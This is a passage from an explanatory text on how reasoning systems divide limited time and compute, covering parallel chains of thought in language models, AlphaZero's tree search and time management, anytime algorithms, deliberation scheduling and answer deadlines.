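When a system takes a vote among 64 answers, it usually waits for the longest chain of thought to finish, although the result may have been clear much earlier. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models every 500 tokens and made them give the answer they had so far. On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead when the longest chain of thought was 31% complete. Very early majorities were often wrong, so a system can't just stop at the first one.

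Their controller uses these provisional answers to end all the chains once the majority answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row, and to end any single chain that has disagreed with the majority for several checks. Both rules apply only after a warm-up period. The table gives results for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three maths competitions.

| Method | Accuracy | Longest chain of dependent tokens | Total tokens |
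|---|---|---|---|
| 64 answers at once, then a vote | 22.8% | 31,600 | 945,700 |
| One answer at a time, with a rule for when to stop | 22.8% | 680,000 | 680,000 |
| Partly in parallel, with a rule for when to stop | 22.8% | 181,400 | 926,500 |
| Parallel-Probe | 23.3% | 20,300 | 735,300 |

Zheng and colleagues simulated all the methods on stored answers, so they measured tokens instead of seconds. The second column of figures is a rough measure of wall-clock time and the third of total work. Sampling one answer at a time used the fewest tokens, because the system could stop once enough answers agreed, but the user would wait more than 20 times as long as with 64 answers at once. Parallel-Probe shortened the wait by 36% and still saved 22% of the tokens.

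They also found that the number and length of chains have to be chosen together. With the same total number of tokens, accuracy varied substantially with how the system divided them between more chains and longer ones, and increasing only one did not always help.

The pruning rule removes the chains that disagree with the majority. On questions where the model usually goes wrong, those may be the only right ones, a problem that the averages don't show. A simple vote would have rejected them anyway, but a system that checks answers well could have found the right answer among them.

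### Threads within one answer

Independent chains of thought repeat much of the same work and finish no sooner than a single chain. To finish sooner, a model has to divide the reasoning. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. While reasoning, it can write a short list of independent subtasks. The system then starts a thread for each, and the threads run at the same time without access to one another. When all have finished, the model reads the results and continues in a single chain. The subtasks can also be different strategies for the same problem. In one example, the model opened separate threads for an algebraic and a numerical approach.

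Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a modest-sized reasoning model. They had GPT-5 rewrite 959 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to put independent parts in separate threads, then trained the model on these and afterward on about 17,500 of its own solutions in the same format. In the last stage, a right answer earned one point, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for shortening the longest chain. A wrong answer earned no bonus, so the reward gave no incentive to trade accuracy for speed.

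ThreadWeaver compares the result with the same model after equivalent training without threads. The speed-up is the length of the sequential model's chain divided by the length of ThreadWeaver's longest chain, averaged over the problems in each set.

| Problem set | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 1.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.03 |
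| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 1.16 |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 1.23 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 1.53 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 1.21 |
| Average | 72.2% | 71.9% | 1.22 |

The average counts every problem set equally, and the gain is smaller if longer problems count for more. The longest chain fell from 15,100 to 13,200 tokens on average, a speed-up of 1.14. Speed-ups on individual problems varied widely, up to 3.56.

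The gains required few extra tokens. On AIME 2024, ThreadWeaver wrote 21,100 tokens per problem in total, against 19,400 for the sequential model, and shortened the longest chain to 16,900. The increase in processor time was much larger. On 50 problems from MATH500, four graphics processors took 142 seconds on average and one took 162, again a speed-up of 1.14. The four processors were thus reserved for 3.5 times as many processor-seconds, and spent much of that time idle while the model worked in a single chain.

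Amdahl's law describes this limit. If a share f of the work can be divided perfectly among m processors and the rest has to run in order, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/m).

With four processors, a speed-up of 1.14 corresponds to an f of about one sixth. If f stayed the same, the speed-up could not exceed 1.2 even with unlimited processors. Real threads also differ in length, and the model has to wait for the slowest one.

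How much parallel threads help depends more on a problem's structure than on the length of its solution. Solutions to AIME 2025 problems were the longest in the test, yet threads hardly shortened them. ThreadWeaver gained most on Minerva Math, where many problems contain independent calculations or checks.

### Teams of agents

A team of agents divides a task among several model runs, each with its own instructions and often its own tools. Agents can do more than threads within one answer, because each can search, write files or run programs for a long time before it reports back. They also need more coordination, because someone has to divide the task and each agent has only the information in its instructions and the other agents' reports.

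An example with invented numbers shows when dividing work among agents is worthwhile. A single agent needs 70 minutes to read ten documents at 6 minutes each and then write a summary in 10 minutes. A team needs 1 minute to divide the documents, and the agent that writes the summary needs 2 minutes to read each of the other agents' reports.

| Agents reading documents | Wall-clock time (minutes) | Total work (agent-minutes) |
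|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no team | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 45 | 75 |
| 5 | 33 | 81 |
| 10 | 37 | 91 |

Five agents finish in less than half the time one agent takes. Ten agents are slower than five because reading the extra reports takes more time than the extra readers save.

Now suppose the task is a ten-step calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. A team that gives each step to a different agent can't finish sooner than a single agent, since only one agent can work at a time. It also has to hand the work over nine times. If each handover takes a minute and loses something essential one time in twenty, the team takes nine minutes longer than a single agent and completes all nine handovers without such a loss only 63% of the time. A second agent can still help by checking the finished calculation or attempting it independently.

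Real tasks usually mix both kinds of work, and the mixture can matter a lot even for one model on one subject, as with the speed-ups of 1.53 on Minerva Math and 1.03 on AIME 2025. Coordination also uses part of a team's budget, and when the budget is small, a simpler arrangement can do better, as it did against Dahal and colleagues' four-stage controller.

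## AlphaZero: a fast network guiding a slower search

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2017, shortly after AlphaGo Zero, a very similar program that plays only Go. Both programs combine a fast and a slow way of choosing a move. The fast one is a neural network that evaluates a position once, giving a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The slow one is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores thousands of possible continuations.

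### One simulation

The search grows a tree of positions from the current one, and each simulation adds one position to it. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

- P, the probability that the network gave the move;
- N, the number of simulations that have gone through the move;
- Q, the average value of the positions those simulations reached, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, as seen by the player making the move.

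Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, divide a simulation into three steps:

1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, and repeats this from each new position until it reaches one that it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Evaluate: the network gives this position a value, v, and a probability for each of its moves.
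3. Back up: for every move on the path, the program adds 1 to N and includes v in the average Q, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

The term U is a bonus for exploration:

U = c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N),

where ΣN is the number of simulations that have gone through any move from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Because of P, the program first tries the moves that the network favours. Dividing by 1 + N shrinks the bonus each time the program tries the move. The square root grows slowly, so a neglected move eventually gets another chance. After many simulations the bonuses are small, and Q matters most.

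Earlier Go programs usually evaluated a new position by playing quick moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero instead uses the network's estimate of the position's value.

### Four simulations by hand

Suppose c is 1 and a position has three legal moves, X, Y and Z, to which the network gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table gives Q + U for each move at the start of each simulation. The bonuses all start at zero because ΣN is zero, and this example breaks the tie in favour of the most probable move.

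| Simulation | X | Y | Z | Move chosen | Value of the new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | X | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Y | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | Y | 0.4 |

In the second simulation, X has an average value of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. The program follows X again, then uses the same formula to pick the opponent's best reply. The position after that reply is bad, which lowers the average for X to −0.1, so the program turns to Y, which looks better than the network's probabilities suggested.

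If the averages stayed at −0.1 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z, then after 800 simulations the program would have visited Y about 760 times, X 33 times and Z 6 times. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits, because a move needs many good evaluations to collect the most visits, while one lucky evaluation can give it a high average.

The program can stop after any simulation and still have a move to play, so the search is an anytime algorithm. After a move, the program starts its next search from the new position and keeps the part of the tree below it.

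### How the network learns from the search

The network starts with random settings and learns only from games that the program plays against itself. For every position in these games, the program runs a search and records the share of visits each move received, π. When the game ends, it also records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, equal the visit shares.

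In the example, training would push the probability of Y from 30% towards 95% and that of X from 60% towards 4%. The next search starts from these better probabilities, so it spends fewer simulations on X and can look further ahead. Its results then improve the network again. During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that the search also tries moves the network considers unlikely.

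Like chunking in Soar, this training stores the results of a search for later use, but in a single network instead of separate rules.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. The program then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

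AlphaZero trained for chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games and using more than 5,000 specialised processors (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its search during a match is therefore only a small part of the computing behind each move.

### What the network and the search each add

The AlphaGo Zero paper measured how well a fully trained network played with and without search. The programs in its 2017 tournament had five seconds per move. On the paper's Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

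| Program | Rating | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, this means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, a rate too low to check by playing games. The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search.

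A better network also makes the same search stronger. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo Zero's search with several networks trained on the same games. Replacing the type of network used in AlphaGo Lee with a more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two to predict moves and values added about 600 more.

The credit can't be divided neatly between the network and the search, because the network learned by imitating searches. Its rating of 3,055 already includes the benefit of millions of searches during training.

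Search can also fail when the network's value estimates are poor. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, added random errors to the value estimates of several search methods on puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube. As the errors grew, one method gradually went from solving nearly every puzzle to solving none, and Monte Carlo tree search behaved similarly. Methods that searched through larger intermediate goals were much less sensitive because they consulted the value estimates less often.

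### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's main chess opponent was Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which skips moves it can prove are no better than one it has already examined, and rated positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the final results.

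| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The conditions of the first match drew criticism, and in the second Stockfish ran with its settings from the 2016 championship. Positions per second don't measure computing power, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips built for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

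In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero's rating rose more than Stockfish's as thinking time increased from 40 milliseconds per move. In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 46% of games with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

The preprint suggests why a slow, selective search can compete. A network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Alpha-beta search takes the best value for each side at every step, so one large error can pass up to the root of the search tree and decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many values, so the errors tend to cancel out.

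These results are old, and they don't show that AlphaZero's tree search is better than alpha-beta search today. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020, according to Haque (2021). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a new kind of network for Leela in *Chessformer*. It added over 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in major tournaments. But Stockfish was ahead in one public ranking in April 2026, with 3,652 points against 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

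### Strong play without search, or with very little

Networks have become much stronger on their own. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters, trained to imitate Stockfish's judgement, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that it rated only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. They call such networks master-level and think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has tested them in slow games. The network's skill may also be narrow. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), it falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

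*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Miłosz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network from Leela Chess Zero, playing without any search, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. The network had learned to imitate how often a search visited each move, which Miłosz and colleagues consider poor preparation for playing alone. The most-visited move is only a rough guide to the move a player should make when no search will follow. A network without search also reaches different positions from those in its training games.

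They therefore continued training the network on games it played against itself without search, penalising it for giving up moves it had originally considered promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play.

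In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was its second choice. Even a short search might correct many of these mistakes, because the program would try the second choice after a bad result from the first. The extra training didn't recover any solution that the network had given a probability below about 5%.

A search can also be too short to help. In the example with X, Y and Z, a program that stopped after three simulations would have tried X twice and Y once. It would play X, even though Y looked better by then. Training on these visit shares would raise the network's probability for X from 60% to 67%, making it favor the worse-looking move more strongly.

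DeepMind researchers addressed this problem in 2022 with a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero. It samples a few candidate moves according to the network's probabilities, divides the simulations among them in rounds, and drops the weaker half after each round. With long searches it was about as strong as earlier programs, and with very short ones it was clearly stronger.

### Spending the clock

In tournament games, AlphaZero spent one twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*. With 3 hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, that comes to 9 minutes for the first move, about 3.4 minutes for the 21st and 1.4 minutes for the 41st. The program can't run out of time this way, but it spends as long on an obvious move as on a difficult one.

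Leela Chess Zero offers the same rule as an option and lets the user change the divisor of 20. According to its *Time manager Alphazero*, a lower divisor uses more time early in the game and a higher one saves more for later.

Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested several more flexible rules. They started from a rule that divides the remaining time equally among the moves expected to remain. Their main program played Go on a 13 × 13 board with 30 seconds for the whole game, against an opponent without a time limit. Each row of the table is based on 5,000 games.

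| Rule for thinking time | Games won |
|---|---|
| Equal time for each expected move | 25.5% |
| Stop when no other move can catch up | 25.3% |
| Think longer in the opening | 32.0% |
| Think longer if the most-visited move isn't the one with the highest value | 35.8% |
| Think longer if the two most-visited moves are close | 36.5% |
| Stop when no other move can catch up, and plan searches twice as long | 36.7% |
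| Stop when another move is unlikely to catch up, and plan searches 2.5 times as long | 39.1% |

The fourth rule would apply after the third simulation in the example, when X had the most visits but Y had the higher value. One more simulation gave them equal visits.

Stopping searches early didn't help on its own, because the saved time piled up until late in the game. It helped when the program planned longer searches from the start, since some would end early.

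The best rule stops the search when

remaining simulations × 0.4 < visits to the leading move − visits to the second.

Suppose the program has completed 600 of 1,000 planned simulations, with 330 visits to the leading move and 150 to the second. The second move could still overtake the first if it received all 400 remaining simulations. But the stopping rule, a practical use of the value of computation, assumes that it will receive at most 40% of them, or 160. That is less than the lead of 180, so the search stops.

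When the program spent the same time on every move, about 30 seconds per game, it won only 27.6% of games. It needed 49 seconds per game, 63% more, to win as often as it did in 30 seconds with varying time per move.

With the best rule, the program won 65.0% of games at Connect-4, 58.2% at Breakthrough and 54.8% at Othello against a copy that gave each expected move equal time. A 50% win rate would mean no gain. Thinking longer in the opening helped in Connect-4 but made no clear difference in Breakthrough or Othello.

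None of these programs used a neural network, so the gains may differ for AlphaZero's successors. The rules would still work, since they need only the visit counts and values that every Monte Carlo tree search keeps. Haque notes that Leela Chess Zero's network also predicts how many moves are left in the game, which Baier and Winands' programs had to estimate from past games.

### Where AlphaZero works in parallel

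AlphaZero's network and search work in sequence to produce a single answer. Within a simulation, the search needs the network's earlier outputs to choose a path, and when it reaches a new position, it has to wait for the network to evaluate it. The two are therefore not separate strategies running in parallel, although Liu and Wang call AlphaZero a "canonical example" of a parallel combination.

AlphaZero is more like a hierarchical combination. Its selection formula acts as a controller, using the results so far to decide which line of play gets the next simulation. Unlike SOFAI, which chooses between its fast and slow solvers, AlphaZero uses both the network and the search in every simulation.

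AlphaGo Zero runs many simulations in parallel, with several threads searching the same tree. When a thread reaches a new position, it puts the position in a queue and waits for the network, which evaluates eight positions at a time. This makes better use of the processors than evaluating them one by one.

The program uses a "virtual loss" to keep threads that start together from all following the same path. It temporarily counts each simulation in progress as a defeat. Suppose two threads start at the fourth simulation of the example. The first chooses Y, and the virtual loss lowers the average value of Y from 0.4 to −0.3 until the result arrives. The scores are then 0.30 for X, 0.20 for Z and −0.10 for Y, so the second thread chooses X.

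A single thread would have waited for the first result, 0.4, and then tried Y again. The second thread didn't have that result and spent its simulation on a weaker move. Parallel simulations therefore save wall-clock time, but each one may be slightly less useful than it would be in sequence.

AlphaGo Zero won its 100 games against AlphaGo Lee on a single machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. DeepMind used large-scale parallel computing for training instead, with thousands of processors playing separate games at once. Unlike the runs in a race, every game was useful, because the network could learn from it.

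## Choosing and ordering strategies under a deadline

AlphaZero can play a move whenever its time runs out, so having less time only makes it play worse. Strategies A, B and C from the earlier sections, by contrast, produce nothing until they finish. They take 1, 5 and 30 minutes and succeed 30%, 60% and 95% of the time, respectively. With a 29-minute deadline, running C is a waste of time.

The probability-over-cost rule gives A, B, C as the order with the shortest average time, but that average assumes the solver has time to try all three if needed. The table compares this order with the best plan for each deadline.

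| Deadline (minutes) | Success with the order A, B, C | Best plan | Success with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | A | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | B | 60% |
| 6 | 72% | A, B | 72% |
| 30 | 72% | C | 95% |
| 31 | 72% | A, C | 96.5% |
| 35 | 72% | B, C | 98% |
| 36 | 98.6% | A, B, C | 98.6% |

With 30 minutes, the solver should start C at once. Trying A first leaves 29 minutes, one too few for C, and raises the chance of failure from 5% to 28%. With 31 minutes, both A and C fit, and the rule is useful again for ordering them. The chance of success is the same in either order, but starting with A takes 22 minutes on average and starting with C takes 30.

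### Packing strategies into the time available

Choosing which strategies to run is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different weights and values into a bag with limited room. The weight of a strategy is its running time. The chance that every strategy fails is the product of the separate chances, 1 − p. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which gives each strategy a value of its own:

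v = −ln(1 − p).

This is 0.36 for A, 0.92 for B and 3.00 for C. The best plan is the set of strategies with the highest total value that fits within the deadline. Per minute, A and B are worth more than C, but together they fill only 6 of the 30 minutes, and C doesn't fit into the other 24.

Three strategies can form eight possible sets, but 30 can form more than a billion. A program can avoid listing them all by filling in a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each minute. Each entry is the highest value possible with the strategies considered so far and that much time. It is either the best value without the new strategy or the new strategy's value plus the best value the earlier strategies can give in the remaining time, whichever is larger. For 30 strategies and an hour, the table has about 1,800 entries.

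This works well when the times are small whole numbers, but no method is known that is efficient in every case. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in the tutorial slides *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, mention Oren Etzioni's 1989 proof that choosing a sequence of methods is NP-complete for an agent with several goals, several methods for each goal and one deadline. Ruml (2019), in *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning*, reports a similar result for searches whose plans expire at different times. If the deadlines are known, at least one optimal schedule runs each search without interruption, but finding such a schedule is NP-hard.

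### When the quick strategies should still go first

The example makes C as awkward as possible, because C can succeed only in the last second. Suppose instead that C can succeed at any moment, with an exponentially distributed run time and still a 95% chance of success within 30 minutes. Because C no longer needs the full 30 minutes, the solver can run the quick strategies first, A and then B, and give C the remaining 24 minutes. It then succeeds 97.5% of the time, against 95% for C alone. Ruml notes that the best schedule is also easy to compute when each extra minute on a search reduces the logarithm of its chance of failure by less than the minute before.

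An uncertain deadline is another reason to start with the quick strategies. If the deadline may be either 6 or 30 minutes away, A and B give 72% in both cases, while C gives 95% with the long deadline and nothing with the short one. C is better only if the long deadline is more than 76% likely. If the solver knows nothing about the deadline, it can use the doubling schedules described earlier.

A rough answer can also serve as a fallback. Suppose a delivery company has one method that finds a route worth 60 in one minute, and another that takes 30 minutes and finds a route worth 100, but fails one time in twenty. With 31 minutes, running the quick method first raises the average from 95 to 98, and the van always has a route. With 30 minutes, the company can run only one method, so it must choose between a certain 60 and an average of 95. It should take the certain 60 only if having no route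 would cost it more than 700.

A second processor removes the conflict by running A and then B while the first runs C, so the solver reaches 98.6% within 30 minutes instead of 36.

### Performance profiles

Whether a shorter run is useful depends on how a strategy's answer improves over time. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, studied this question for robots and introduced the term "anytime algorithm". In one of their examples, a robot must recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects.

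A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each running time:

Q(t) = Σ q × P(q | t),

where P(q | t) is the probability that the answer has quality q after time t. If an algorithm's answer after ten seconds is equally likely to have a quality of 0.8 or 0.6, then Q(10) is 0.7. The profile of an algorithm that either finishes or produces nothing is a single step, as with C. When quality can only be "solved" or "not solved", the profile is the same as the run-time distribution, as *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (2011) points out.

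Developers usually build a profile by running the algorithm on sample problems and recording the quality at regular intervals. This can take a lot of computing. Greenwald and Zilberstein mention that a profile for finding short round trips through 12 cities required a thousand random problems, and they know of no theory for extending such a profile to other kinds of problem. Sorting problems into classes and making a profile for each is a partial remedy.

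Expected quality can also be misleading when an answer is useful only if it meets a minimum quality. If that minimum is 0.75, the algorithm in the example gives a useful answer half the time after ten seconds, even though its expected quality is below 0.75.

With a profile, a controller can calculate when to stop. Greenwald and Zilberstein use an algorithm with quality 1 − e^(−0.2t) and a cost of 0.02 for each unit of time. Quality rises quickly at first and then flattens, and the value after costs,

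1 − e^(−0.2t) − 0.02t,

peaks at 0.67 when t is about 11.5. The algorithm should therefore stop there even if the deadline is at 20. If the deadline is at 8, it should use all the time it has.

### Dividing time among several tasks

Dean and Boddy mainly study how to divide one processor's time among several tasks with different deadlines, which they call deliberation scheduling. They assume that the algorithms are interruptible, that the tasks don't affect each other, and that each additional second on a task improves its answer by no more than the previous second did.

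Their method works backward from the last deadline. It divides the time into short slices and gives each slice to the task that would gain most from it, among tasks whose deadlines come after it.

Suppose a robot must classify two objects on the belt, X within 3 seconds and Y within 6. The table gives invented probabilities of a correct classification.

| Seconds of analysis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
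|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 60% | 68% | – | – |
| Y | 45% | 70% | 84% | 95% | 97% |

The last three seconds can only go to Y, because X will already have left the belt. That brings Y to 84%. For the third second, the robot compares a gain of 40 points for X with 11 for Y, so X gets it. X also gets the second one, for a gain of 20 points against 11. For the first second, the gain is 8 points for X and 11 for Y, so Y gets it. X ends up with two seconds and Y with four, and the robot classifies 1.55 objects correctly on average. It can analyse X for two seconds and then Y for four, since the order within the first three seconds doesn't matter.

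Working forward would be worse. Y gets the first second because it offers the larger gain, 45 points against 40. X gets the next second and Y the third, after which X is no longer available. The robot spends one second on X and five on Y, for an average of 1.37. Working backward avoids this because it assigns the late seconds to Y before deciding whether Y needs any early ones.

Dean and Boddy show that the plan can be brought as close to the best possible as desired by making the slices short enough. The method doesn't apply to tasks that produce nothing until they finish, and for those the robot again faces a knapsack-like problem. Dean and Boddy leave out the time the robot spends on scheduling, which they consider negligible when there are few tasks.

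For a robot whose only goal is to finish an action as early as possible, a second of thinking counts the same as a second of acting. The robot should stop thinking once another second of thought would shorten the action by less than a second.

Tasks often depend on each other. In Greenwald and Zilberstein's example, a hospital system first diagnoses a patient and then plans the treatment, and the patient recovers only if both are right. If the diagnosis starts with a quality of q₁ and improves by a₁ per minute, and the treatment plan starts at q₂ and improves by a₂, the best time to spend on diagnosis out of a total of t minutes is

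x = t/2 + q₂/(2a₂) − q₁/(2a₁).

Suppose the diagnosis starts at 20% and the treatment plan at 50%, and each improves by 5 points for each minute spent on it. With ten minutes, the formula gives eight to the diagnosis and two to the treatment plan, which brings both to 60% and the chance of recovery to 36%. Dividing the time equally gives 34%.

Combining the two steps this way makes the system a contract algorithm, even if each step can be interrupted at any moment. Someone who interrupts the system after seven minutes gets a diagnosis but only the treatment plan the system started with.

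### Progressive processing

In deliberation scheduling, the system decides how long to run each algorithm, whereas in progressive processing it decides which of several prepared steps to carry out. Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2000), in *Optimal scheduling of progressive processing tasks*, describe progressive processing as a way to satisfy a set of requests under time pressure by limiting the work on each one, which is possible because each task's structure is laid out in advance. They suggest it for information retrieval, automated diagnosis, image tracking and speech recognition.

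Scheduling is difficult because nobody knows exactly how long a step will take. *Handling Duration Uncertainty in Meta-Level Control of Progressive Processing* (Mouaddib and Zilberstein, 1997) presents an early method that makes a schedule and revises it as steps finish early or late. Describing durations by probabilities reduced the number of revisions. A later version replaced the schedule with a policy, a table that gives the best next step for every state of the task and every amount of time left. Mouaddib and Zilberstein (1998) report that the policy clearly outperformed existing rules of thumb for scheduling retrieval requests.

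The calculation works backward from the end of the task, as in the testing example in the section on controllers. The value of a step is its own gain plus the value of the best continuation in the remaining time, averaged over the step's possible durations.

Suppose a search engine has found some matching pages and can improve its answer in two ways. Writing a summary takes 2 seconds and adds 20 points of quality. Sorting the pages more carefully adds 30 points but takes either 2 or 5 seconds, with equal probability. A step that isn't finished by the deadline adds nothing.

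| Seconds left | Average gain if sorting goes first | Average gain if the summary goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 |
| 5 or 6 | 40 | 35 |
| 7 or more | 50 | 50 |

The best order depends on how much time is left. With five seconds left, the system should sort first, because sorting is certain to finish and has a 50% chance of leaving enough time for the summary. With four seconds left, sorting might not finish, so the system should write the summary first and try sorting in the remaining two seconds.

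When other requests are waiting, time spent on one request is lost to the others. Zilberstein and Mouaddib (1999) include this loss as an opportunity cost in *Reactive Control of Dynamic Progressive Processing*. In the example, trying to sort with two seconds left gains 15 points on average. If a waiting request would gain 8 points from each second, it would gain 16 points in the same time, so the system should move on.

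### Refining a route with anytime A*

Refinement can also mean rerunning the same method with stricter settings. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route between two places. It keeps a list of places to explore and always continues from the one with the smallest g + h, where g is the distance travelled to reach it and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. If h never overestimates that remaining distance, the first complete route A* selects is the shortest.

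Anytime A* starts by multiplying h by a weight, for example 3. The search then favours places that seem close to the destination and usually finds a route much sooner. With a weight of 3, that route is at most three times as long as the shortest one. The program then lowers the weight in steps, for instance to 2 and 1.5, and keeps the best route so far. When it finishes a search with a weight of 1, its best route is the shortest one.

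The search also shows how much longer its best route could be than the shortest one. No undiscovered route can be shorter than the smallest g + h on the list, so if the best route so far is 130 kilometres long and the smallest g + h is 100, that route is at most 30% too long. A controller can use this limit to decide whether to continue, as Lin's did with the upper and lower limits on the cost of a plan.

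### Starting before the question arrives

Before the deadline starts to matter, an idle system can prepare for problems that may come next. Greenwald and Zilberstein describe a rule by Eric Horvitz, which is to work on the most likely problem first and finish it before starting the next. The length of the work doesn't affect the order, because each second spent preparing for a problem with a 60% chance of coming up saves 0.6 seconds of waiting on average, however long the whole job takes.

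In the position paper *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, Zhang (2026) considers questions that arrive piece by piece, as in speech. Starting early leaves more time to compute but means working with incomplete information. In an example with invented numbers, four passages of a sports report arrive one second apart, a question about them arrives at second 4, and the answer is due at second 4.5.

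| Strategy | Answer ready (seconds) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the question, then count | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Index everything as it arrives | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Guess the question and count, if the guess is right | 4.50 | 1.75 |
| Guess the question and count, if the guess is wrong | 5.50 | 2.75 |

Indexing always meets the deadline. But if the system is limited to 2.75 seconds of computing, it cannot use indexing, and guessing is the only strategy in the table that can meet the deadline.

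### Late answers from language models

Language models that reason before answering are a natural test of these ideas because they take longer and usually give better answers. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measures the value of this extra reasoning when answers have a deadline. In its simulated laboratory, a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting scores 0, apart from tiny deductions. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

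One experiment compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answered directly and one that could think first. With a 60-second deadline, the thinking mode earned 0.123 points more per decision than the direct mode. With a 2.1-second deadline, about half of the thinking mode's answers were late, and its advantage fell to 0.005 points.

For a closer look, they collected answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied the deadline afterward, so that the answers themselves stayed the same:

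| At a 2.1-second deadline | Fast mode | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain over rejecting, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Average gain, answers on time | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Share on time × average gain of all answers | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain actually delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Thinking mode delivered less than half as much quality by the deadline as fast mode. Multiplying the share of answers on time by the average quality of all answers makes thinking look better, but this would be accurate only if late answers were no better than punctual ones, and they were worth about five times as much. Nearly all the punctual answers in thinking mode had used no thinking, so they were no better than fast answers. The most valuable answers, with more than 400 tokens of thinking, gained 0.53 on average, and all of them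 missed the deadline.

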